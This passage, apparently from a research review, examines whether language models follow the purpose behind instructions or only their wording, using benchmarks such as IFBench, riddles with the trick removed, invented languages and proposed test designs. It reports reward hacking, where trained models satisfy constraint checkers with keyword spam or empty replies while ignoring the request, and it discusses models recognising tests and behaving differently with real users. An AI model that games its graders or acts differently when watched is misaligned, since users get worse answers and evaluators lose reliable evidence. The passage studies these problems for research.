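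The Cohere pair is the best evidence, because the researchers say the models differ only in this tuning. Without examples, the tuned model was barely ahead. One example raised its score to 72.8%. Examples with random labels worked as well as correctly labeled ones, so the examples seem mainly to have shown the model that it should answer yes or no. Five examples gave the base model the same information about format, yet it stayed 10 points behind. Tuning therefore seems to have contributed something besides the format, though this is one pair of models.

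Some implicatures are also close to fixed patterns. "Some" nearly always implies "not all", whereas "I've gotta get up early" means "no" only if someone has just offered a late drink. Ruis and colleagues found that GPT-4's lead over Cohere's tuned model came mostly from conventional implicatures, like the first example, and that the two models scored about the same on exchanges that depended on context. Later studies of new constraints test a different ability, so they neither confirm nor overturn these results.

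### Constraints that are new to the model

If a model has learned a general skill of following instructions, it should cope with kinds of constraint it hasn't practised. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues built IFBench to test this (*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, 2025). It works like IFEval but replaces its 25 constraint types with 58 new ones, such as writing every Nth word in French or using twice as many statements as questions. The 300 prompts combine these constraints with real user requests.

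Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. Overfitting probably explains part of the gap, but they also chose IFBench's constraints to be challenging, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

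Another experiment tested whether models can apply a practised constraint to unfamiliar numbers, such as limits of 1 to 20 sentences after practising limits of 20 to 40. Models trained on a different range from the one tested did consistently worse on IFEval than models that had practised the tested range or a wider one. This suggests that the models depended on the particular examples they had practised. However, most answers are shorter than 40 sentences anyway, so a model can meet such a limit without learning to control length.

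Their training method, IF-RLVR, uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. They wrote 29 training constraints that don't appear in IFBench, added IFEval's 25, and attached one or more to each of roughly 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and training favours those with the higher reward:

reward = weighted sum of the constraints that the answer meets

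| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before its own reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |

Tülu's 19-point gain on new constraints is hard to explain by memorised wording. Greater variety in the training constraints also helped. However, the researchers designed the training constraints to exercise skills such as counting and copying, which IFBench also tests. The model could have become better at counting without getting better at interpreting instructions. *VerIF* (2025), which used five broad types of constraint in training, also reports gains on other types, but the gains were larger on the types it covered.

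The training algorithm affected performance on familiar constraints much more than on new ones. The researchers trained the same Tülu model on the same prompts using either reinforcement learning or DPO, which teaches a model to prefer good answers over bad ones. Reinforcement learning beat DPO by 10 points on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, and by 1.3 on IFBench, which tests new ones.

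### What the marking program doesn't reward

The programs that grade IFBench don't check whether a response answers the request. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and wants an answer of at least 972 words that includes certain keywords. The trained model repeats the keywords over and over and never solves the problem. After training, Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

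To fix this, the researchers added a second reward from a model trained to judge answer quality. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score fell to 30%, only about 4.5 points above the untrained model. This version was trained for fewer steps than the usual run, so the comparison isn't exact.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in recent leading models. Those that met more of IFBench's constraints tended to answer the requests less well. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received one request alone, it gave a full explanation, which judge models rated 9.33 out of 10. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The marking program accepted this reply, but the judges rated it 2.

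Odd constraints will make almost any answer worse, so some loss of quality is unavoidable. Yoon and colleagues tested whether better training could reduce it. Before training, the original model answers each prompt with and without the constraints. The researchers then calculate how probable it finds each answer, on average per token, given the request alone. Call these values ℓ₀ for the constrained answer and ℓ₁ for the unconstrained one. Normally ℓ₀ is lower, and a new answer with value ℓ earns

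reward = r if ℓ < ℓ₀

reward = r + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and r > 0

reward = 0 if ℓ > ℓ₁

Here r is the share of constraints met. The bonus favours answers that still fit the request. The upper limit is there because rewarding probability without one led the model to write very predictable text, such as repeated phrases. These are averages over five small-model configurations:

| Training | Constraints met on IFBench | Answer quality, out of 10 |
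|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Reward with the bonus and limit | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Less than half of the gain in constraint-following remained when training included a bonus to protect the answers, but what remained seems to be a more useful skill. On three broader tests marked against written criteria, models trained with the bonus beat their starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained only to satisfy the constraint-checking program beat theirs in 14. Someone who adds a constraint to a question still wants an answer, so training on constraints alone often made models worse at serving even that obvious purpose.

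### Scores in 2026

Recent models score much higher on IFBench. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute that created the benchmark, reported 82.9% for Grok 4.20, 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.9% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. A later edition of Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, ranks Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%.

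IFBench's constraints have been public since 2025, so developers may have trained 2026 models on them or on similar ones. Scores also cluster by developer more than by general ability. Opus 4.7 scored far below GPT-5.5 on IFBench but only three points below it on Artificial Analysis' broader index. An analyst at Artificial Analysis suggests that most companies don't train specifically for the skill IFBench tests, and that improvements in coding rarely carry over to it. Given Yoon and colleagues' results, a lower score could also mean that a model gives more priority to answering the request.

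Opus 4.7's modest score also suggests that the literal reading Anthropic describes in that model is separate from skill at satisfying difficult formal constraints.

High scores on single prompts don't necessarily carry over to conversations. *ComplexIF* (2026) tests combinations of constraints over several turns, and seven open models' scores on it were 46% to 67% of their IFBench scores. Conversation length, between 4 and 10 user turns, made no detectable difference.

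### Whether coverage explains the gains

In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) looked for the most useful tenth of each of two instruction collections, favouring examples that help a model with related tasks when placed in its prompt. Models trained on the selected tenth won more head-to-head comparisons of answer quality than they lost against models trained on the full collection. This was true for both collections and both models tested.

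On IFEval, by contrast, training on all the data beat training on every selected tenth in all four settings, including the tenths chosen by four earlier methods. The gap to the best subset was over 6 points for Llama 3.1 8B on one collection and under 2 on the other. Han and Huang suggest that following instructions depends more on the range of cases in the data than on the quality of individual examples.

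They also attribute the result to scale, and their design doesn't separate scale from coverage. The full collection has more kinds of constraint and ten times as many examples. Researchers could compare a random tenth with a tenth chosen to include every kind of constraint. If the chosen tenth did about as well as the full collection, coverage would be the better explanation.

If models need training examples that cover many kinds of instructions, that would support template matching, or at least a collection of separately learned skills. It would also fit the way safety training creates refusal cues from whatever wording its examples share. But Hewitt and colleagues got fairly good general answers after training on only about a thousand responses. The two findings are compatible if models can mostly answer requests on topic before post-training but need practice with many kinds of exact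 constraints to meet them. The improvement on IFBench's new constraints suggests that some of that practice generalises.

### Checking purpose with the same programs

Neither result shows that post-training teaches models to use an instruction's purpose. Most IFBench constraints have no evident purpose, and Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some may seem contrived. A model can pass a constraint such as writing every Nth word in French without knowing why a user would want it. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints on content and constraints that cover only part of a response. These additions test scope more closely, but a model can do well by following the scope stated in the prompt.

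A program could still mark a test of purpose if the correct length depended on the reason for a rule. Suppose a museum's system prompt reads "Keep object descriptions under 40 words, because we print them on small cards." Staff then make these requests:

| Request | Limit according to the wording | Limit according to the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Describe this vase for its card | Under 40 words | Under 40 words |
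| Describe this vase in detail for the website | Under 40 words | None |
| List some facts about the potter for the vase's card | None | Under 40 words |

All three cases can be graded by counting words. IFBench-style training covers only cases like the first, where a model that ignores the reason for the limit does just as well as one that considers it. The other two would show whether a model extends the limit to text that has to fit on a card and drops it for text that doesn't.

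Researchers could give this test to the same model before and after each stage of post-training. Developers have released suitable versions of OLMo 3. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. If reinforcement learning also made the model more likely to shorten the website description, it would have made the model follow the rule's wording more closely at the expense of its purpose.

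Researchers could test whether post-training can teach the use of purpose by training two copies of a model on many such rules, rewarding one for following the wording and the other for following the purpose. They would then give both copies new rules with unfamiliar reasons, such as a limit on sentence length because an interpreter has to translate each sentence from memory. That reason would not help a copy that had learned only to keep text for cards short, but a copy that had learned to use reasons should keep its sentences short when the interpreter will read them out and relax the limit in a note meant only for the organiser.

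## Why behavioural tests struggle to separate the explanations

Even if the copy that learned to follow purposes passed every one of those new tests, this would not prove that it uses the reasons behind rules, because any finite set of answers fits more than one explanation. A shop assistant that has handled 500 requests correctly may be serving the owner's purpose, or it may be following a shortcut that gives the same 500 replies but a different reply to the next request.

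### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine a woman who has only ever added numbers below 57. She now has to add 68 and 57, and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits addition, so her past answers can't show which one she meant. More practice wouldn't settle it either, because the sceptic can always move the threshold above the largest number she has used.

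Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the puzzle to language models, with the training data in place of the woman's past sums. They conclude that success on a finite set of new cases doesn't establish that a model has acquired the rule. One possible reply is that the woman has a disposition to add, which covers sums she has never done, but they answer that she might equally have a disposition to "quadd". Kripke's own solution was that an answer counts as correct because it survives correction by a community. Barman and colleagues point out that people face that correction all the time, whereas a model's answers in a test are checked only against a fixed list.

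The puzzle applies equally to a new shop employee, so it is not an objection to language models in particular. In practice, it means that a test can support one explanation only against particular rivals that predict different answers.

### A procedure that fails on longer inputs

Barman and colleagues also ran a test in which models didn't have to guess the rule. They gave the models a written procedure for addition: add the last digits and the carry, write down the resulting digit, remove the last digits and repeat. The models had to show every step as well as the sum. When the numbers went from 5 digits to 35, accuracy fell from 90% to 39% for Qwen3-32B and from 82% to 0% for Llama 3.1 70B.

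In a similar experiment, Llama had to determine whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. The prompt instructed it to assume they were, then read from left to right and change its answer at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium-length sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

Barman and colleagues argue that a system with the rule would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests that it never had the rule. That inference is debatable for Qwen. If a model slips at a constant rate per digit and gets 90% of 5-digit sums right, it should get 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right, since they are seven times as long. Qwen's 39% isn't far below that, and a careful person with occasional lapses might show a similar decline. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama, which got none right, so constant slips can't fully explain Llama's result.

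The written steps are more informative. Only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct 5-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps. In the other 66, the model may have recorded the steps incorrectly, or it may have ignored the procedure and added the numbers some other way.

### What one success is worth

Although no test can rule out every rival, a result can still make one explanation more likely than another:

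odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if A is true ÷ probability of the result if B is true)

A hard case is one in which a rule's text and purpose conflict. In this invented example, a model that infers purpose succeeds on a hard case with probability 0.8, a model with a good heuristic with probability 0.75, and a template matcher with probability 0.3. The table shows how results change the odds in favour of purpose inference.

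| Rival explanation | One success multiplies the odds by | Ten successes | Eight successes and two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template matching (0.3) | 2.7 | about 18,000 | about 210 |
| Good heuristic (0.75) | 1.07 | 1.9 | 1.07 |

Ten successes in a row nearly rule out template matching but leave the heuristic almost as likely as before. The last column is more realistic, because a model that succeeds 80% of the time should fail about twice in ten cases. If the model does infer purpose, researchers would typically need four or five hard cases to shift the odds tenfold against template matching, and about 330 to shift them as far against the heuristic. Han and Kim's set contained 36 cases in which the literal and intended readings differ.

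Cases where the wording and purpose of an instruction call for the same response provide even less evidence. If a model that infers purpose would succeed with probability 0.95 and one that matches templates with probability 0.94, ten successes multiply the odds in favour of purpose inference by only about 1.1.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so ten variations on the smoking charger don't count as ten cases. Researchers must also fix the probabilities in advance, because anyone who has seen the answers can invent a heuristic that predicts all of them, as the sceptic does with quus. Such a heuristic should start with very low odds, because it is one of countless rules that fit the same answers.

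### Riddles with the trick removed

A heuristic is more likely to succeed on a hard case if the right answer is common in training data, as with the guide dog in the restaurant. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses questions written so that the remembered answer is wrong.

One study changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no clever explanation. Nine models answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

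| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the altered riddles involved looking for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version, which is good evidence that memory was interfering.

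The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. Participants solved only half the original riddles, and the researchers excluded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle, so most participants had no remembered answer to resist. People who know these riddles by heart would be a better comparison, and some of them would presumably give the horse's name too. The question "How is this possible?" also implies that something needs explaining, so a reader trying to infer the questioner's intent might reasonably look for a trick.

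None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well without it, so not all language models fail this way.

### Languages that nobody speaks

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, set tasks that models should not be able to answer from memory. They argue against the strong form of the "stochastic parrot" view, that models can only recombine surface patterns in text. They described the rules of invented languages in ordinary English, without examples, and asked models to apply them. They also searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

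Their neatest experiment puts the same material in two prompts but gives it a different role in each. All the prompts ask for a story of about 20 sentences. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| What the prompt contains | Median share of rare letter pairs in the story |
|---|---|
| A request for an ordinary English story | 0% |
| A list of letter pairs that are rare in English, and a request for an ordinary English story | 0.2% |
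| The same list, described as the building blocks of a new language, and a request for a story in that language | 57% |

If models just repeated what was in the prompt, the last two rows would be similar. OLMo and a Qwen model with reasoning turned on showed much the same pattern, though just having the list in the prompt had a small effect on every model. A Llama model without post-training didn't reliably distinguish the two prompts that contained the list.

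Some models also produced translations into an invented language that exactly matched the answer key, even when the correct translation shared no characters with the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models can sometimes do this. More often, they measured whether outputs moved in the predicted direction, for example whether a translation was closer to the correct one than a random string was, which is an easy standard to meet.

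These results are compatible with the riddle results, because a model may be able to follow a description of something new and still give a remembered answer when a question looks familiar. An operator may therefore have more trouble with a nearly standard rule that contains one unusual exception than with a rule unlike any other. Neither study tests whether models infer purpose, since a literal reader could write the invented languages correctly without knowing why anyone wanted them.

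### Right answers from the wrong rule, and the reverse

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that performance can either overstate or understate competence. They used 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The models had to state the rule as well as produce the grid, and the researchers classified the rules by hand.

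Given the grids as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of them right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the numbers that stood for their colours, and remove the first two.

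When the models received the grids as images, accuracy understated their ability. Gemini produced the correct grid for 5.8% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 23.5%.

People always saw images, so they couldn't have used the colour numbers as a shortcut. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct grids. A stated rule may also not be the one that produced the grid, although the rule and grid matched in over 90% of the cases they checked.

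Barman and colleagues' word problems more cleanly separate knowing a rule from applying it. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct general formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied the formula correctly to new numbers in 181 of those 191, but in only 90 when the researchers extended the scale of the numbers. The formula was the same, so the additional failures came from applying it. Similarly, a model that writes 45 words for a museum card with a 40-word limit may know why the limit exists but have miscounted.

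### Tests that look like tests

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If a system prompt contains only a ban on discussing competitors' products, and the customer's only message is about a rival's smoking charger, the conversation looks like a researcher designed it. A model that saw many such cases in training could score very well by learning to make a sensible exception whenever a rule conflicts with a harmless request, but still follow the literal wording with real customers. The student who tested o3 on the training script similarly suspected that the model recognised the cover stories as made up.

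Researchers can make a model less likely to recognise a test by placing hard cases inside long, dull conversations from real use. They can't easily confirm that this worked, because the model may recognise the test without writing anything about it.

### Graders that read literally

A program can't usually tell whether a reply serves a purpose, so researchers often use a judge model, which must itself interpret the grading rule. Suppose the judge is told to fail any reply that makes a false claim about a kettle, and the reply to a question about a kettle describes a toaster. A judge that applies only the wording of the rule would pass that reply. Han and Kim's results suggest that such literal grading could be common with some models.

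Literal grading directly weakens the evidence. Suppose the grader reads 40% of hard cases literally, and in those cases marks the reply that serves the purpose as wrong and the literal reply as right. The recorded success rates become

purpose inference: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

template matching: 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46

Each recorded success now multiplies the odds by 1.2 instead of 2.7.

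The number of rules a judge model is given at once also affects its verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six judge models on 500 conversations and 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, giving them the rules either one at a time or all together. The verdicts differed significantly between the two conditions for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. Almost always, the judge found fewer violations when given all the rules together. This was true even of the rule about respecting both the letter and the spirit of instructions.

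Verdicts on a single rule become more lenient when the judge sees other rules alongside it. There is no agreed set of correct verdicts, so the more lenient ones aren't necessarily worse. Lawyers also read a provision in light of those around it. With all 57 rules, a judge's verdict on the whole set conflicted with its separate verdicts in 40% to 80% of conversations, but some of that follows from the number of rules. If a judge wrongly flagged each rule 2% of the time, 68% of faultless conversations would get at least one false alarm. That doesn't explain the greater leniency on single rules.

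### Whether people match patterns too

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, challenge the assumption that pattern matching and real reasoning are alternatives. They gave people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with two possible endings. In one scene, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is colder, because the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79% of people chose it. When the scene mentioned stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder".

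Details such as whether a question about heat mentioned coffee or stew affected the answers of both people and models, though they wouldn't matter to someone reasoning from a general understanding of heat. People and models also tended to get the same questions wrong. People tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw a question again, so inattention doesn't explain the errors.

Studdiford and Lupyan then examined attention heads, the separate units of a model's attention mechanism. Some heads responded mainly to the abstract relation in a scene, such as "north of", and others to the particular objects. Switching off the object-sensitive heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads had less effect. They conclude that everyday reasoning about causes relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. They don't deny that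 either can reason abstractly. People can step back and see their mistakes, and the strongest models scored higher than people, with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 71%. These models' answers also resembled people's less.

Some of the human "errors" seem reasonable. A writer who mentions stew and then a stove usually means that someone is heating the stew, and a reader who assumes this is inferring what the writer meant. Sensitivity to content can therefore reflect inference about intent as well as a failure of abstract reasoning.

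If "pattern matching" covers every response learned from experience, it also covers what the shop's best employee does, and the label gives an operator no information. It still matters which features the pattern depends on. One pattern might depend on whether a message names a competitor's product, and another on whether the reply would send the customer to a different shop. These two learned patterns give opposite answers about the cheaper kettle. Studdiford and Lupyan relied on this kind of distinction when they compared changes to a scene that affect the right answer with changes that don't. A pattern that followed the owner's purpose through every change of wording, product and reason would amount to estimating what the owner wanted.

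If people are inconsistent too, a model shouldn't have to be perfectly consistent to count as inferring intent. The question of whether models infer intent remains, but researchers need people's answers to the same cases to set a suitable standard.

### Designs that discriminate better

The most useful tests would keep a rule's wording fixed and change its purpose, as in the proposed test of the ban on ellipses. In another constructed example, a campsite tells its assistant, "Do not suggest the north path to groups." In one version of the prompt, the stated reason is that the path passes the bedroom window of a nurse who sleeps during the day. In the other, the reason is that the path crosses a footbridge that could collapse under a group.

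| Daytime request | Text alone | Because of the sleeping nurse | Because of the weak bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guest wants to practise the trumpet on the north path | Allow | Decline | Allow |
| Twelve guests want to walk the north path in complete silence | Decline | Allow | Decline |

Researchers would ask the same question once under each reason and count a success only if both replies were right. With the invented figures from before, a model that infers purpose succeeds on a pair with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A heuristic that ignores the reason gives the same replies under both, so if it is right 75% of the time under one reason, it is right only 25% of the time under the other. Its chance of success on a pair is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, and no such heuristic can have a chance above 0.25.

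Each success now multiplies the odds by 3.4. About five pairs would typically shift the odds tenfold against the heuristic, compared with about 330 single cases. The same switch of purpose could also guide a search of the model's internals, as in the proposed test with the two shops.

A model could still pass by using a heuristic that responds to the reason, so researchers would again need versions that state each reason without the rule. Unfamiliar settings and odd reasons make such a heuristic less likely. Researchers can also search training data for similar cases, as Zimmerman and colleagues did.

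Near-scope pairs, in which two requests look alike but the rule's purpose covers only one, show what a model reacts to. The altered riddles have a similar structure, but each pair contains only a change that matters. A better design would add a change of the same size that doesn't matter. With the sleeping nurse, replacing the trumpet with a pack of cards should change the reply, and replacing it with a trombone shouldn't. Researchers could then calculate

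purpose sensitivity = share of replies that change when the purpose requires it − share of replies that change when it doesn't

A model that never changes its reply scores zero, and so does one that changes it at every new word.

Finally, researchers should put each case to the model many times. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, the overall scores hardly changed. But a model's stated rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of the cases they could compare, so a single reply is weak evidence of how a model handles a particular case. Repetition also shows how failures are distributed. A model that scores 80% may be right eight times out of ten on every case, which looks like random slips. Or it may always be right on eight cases out of ten and always wrong on the other two, which suggests either a heuristic that stops working at a particular point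 or a consistently wrong guess about the purpose. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers could state the purpose more explicitly in the failing cases. The failures should then disappear if the model had guessed the purpose wrongly, but continue if it was using a heuristic that doesn't depend on the purpose.
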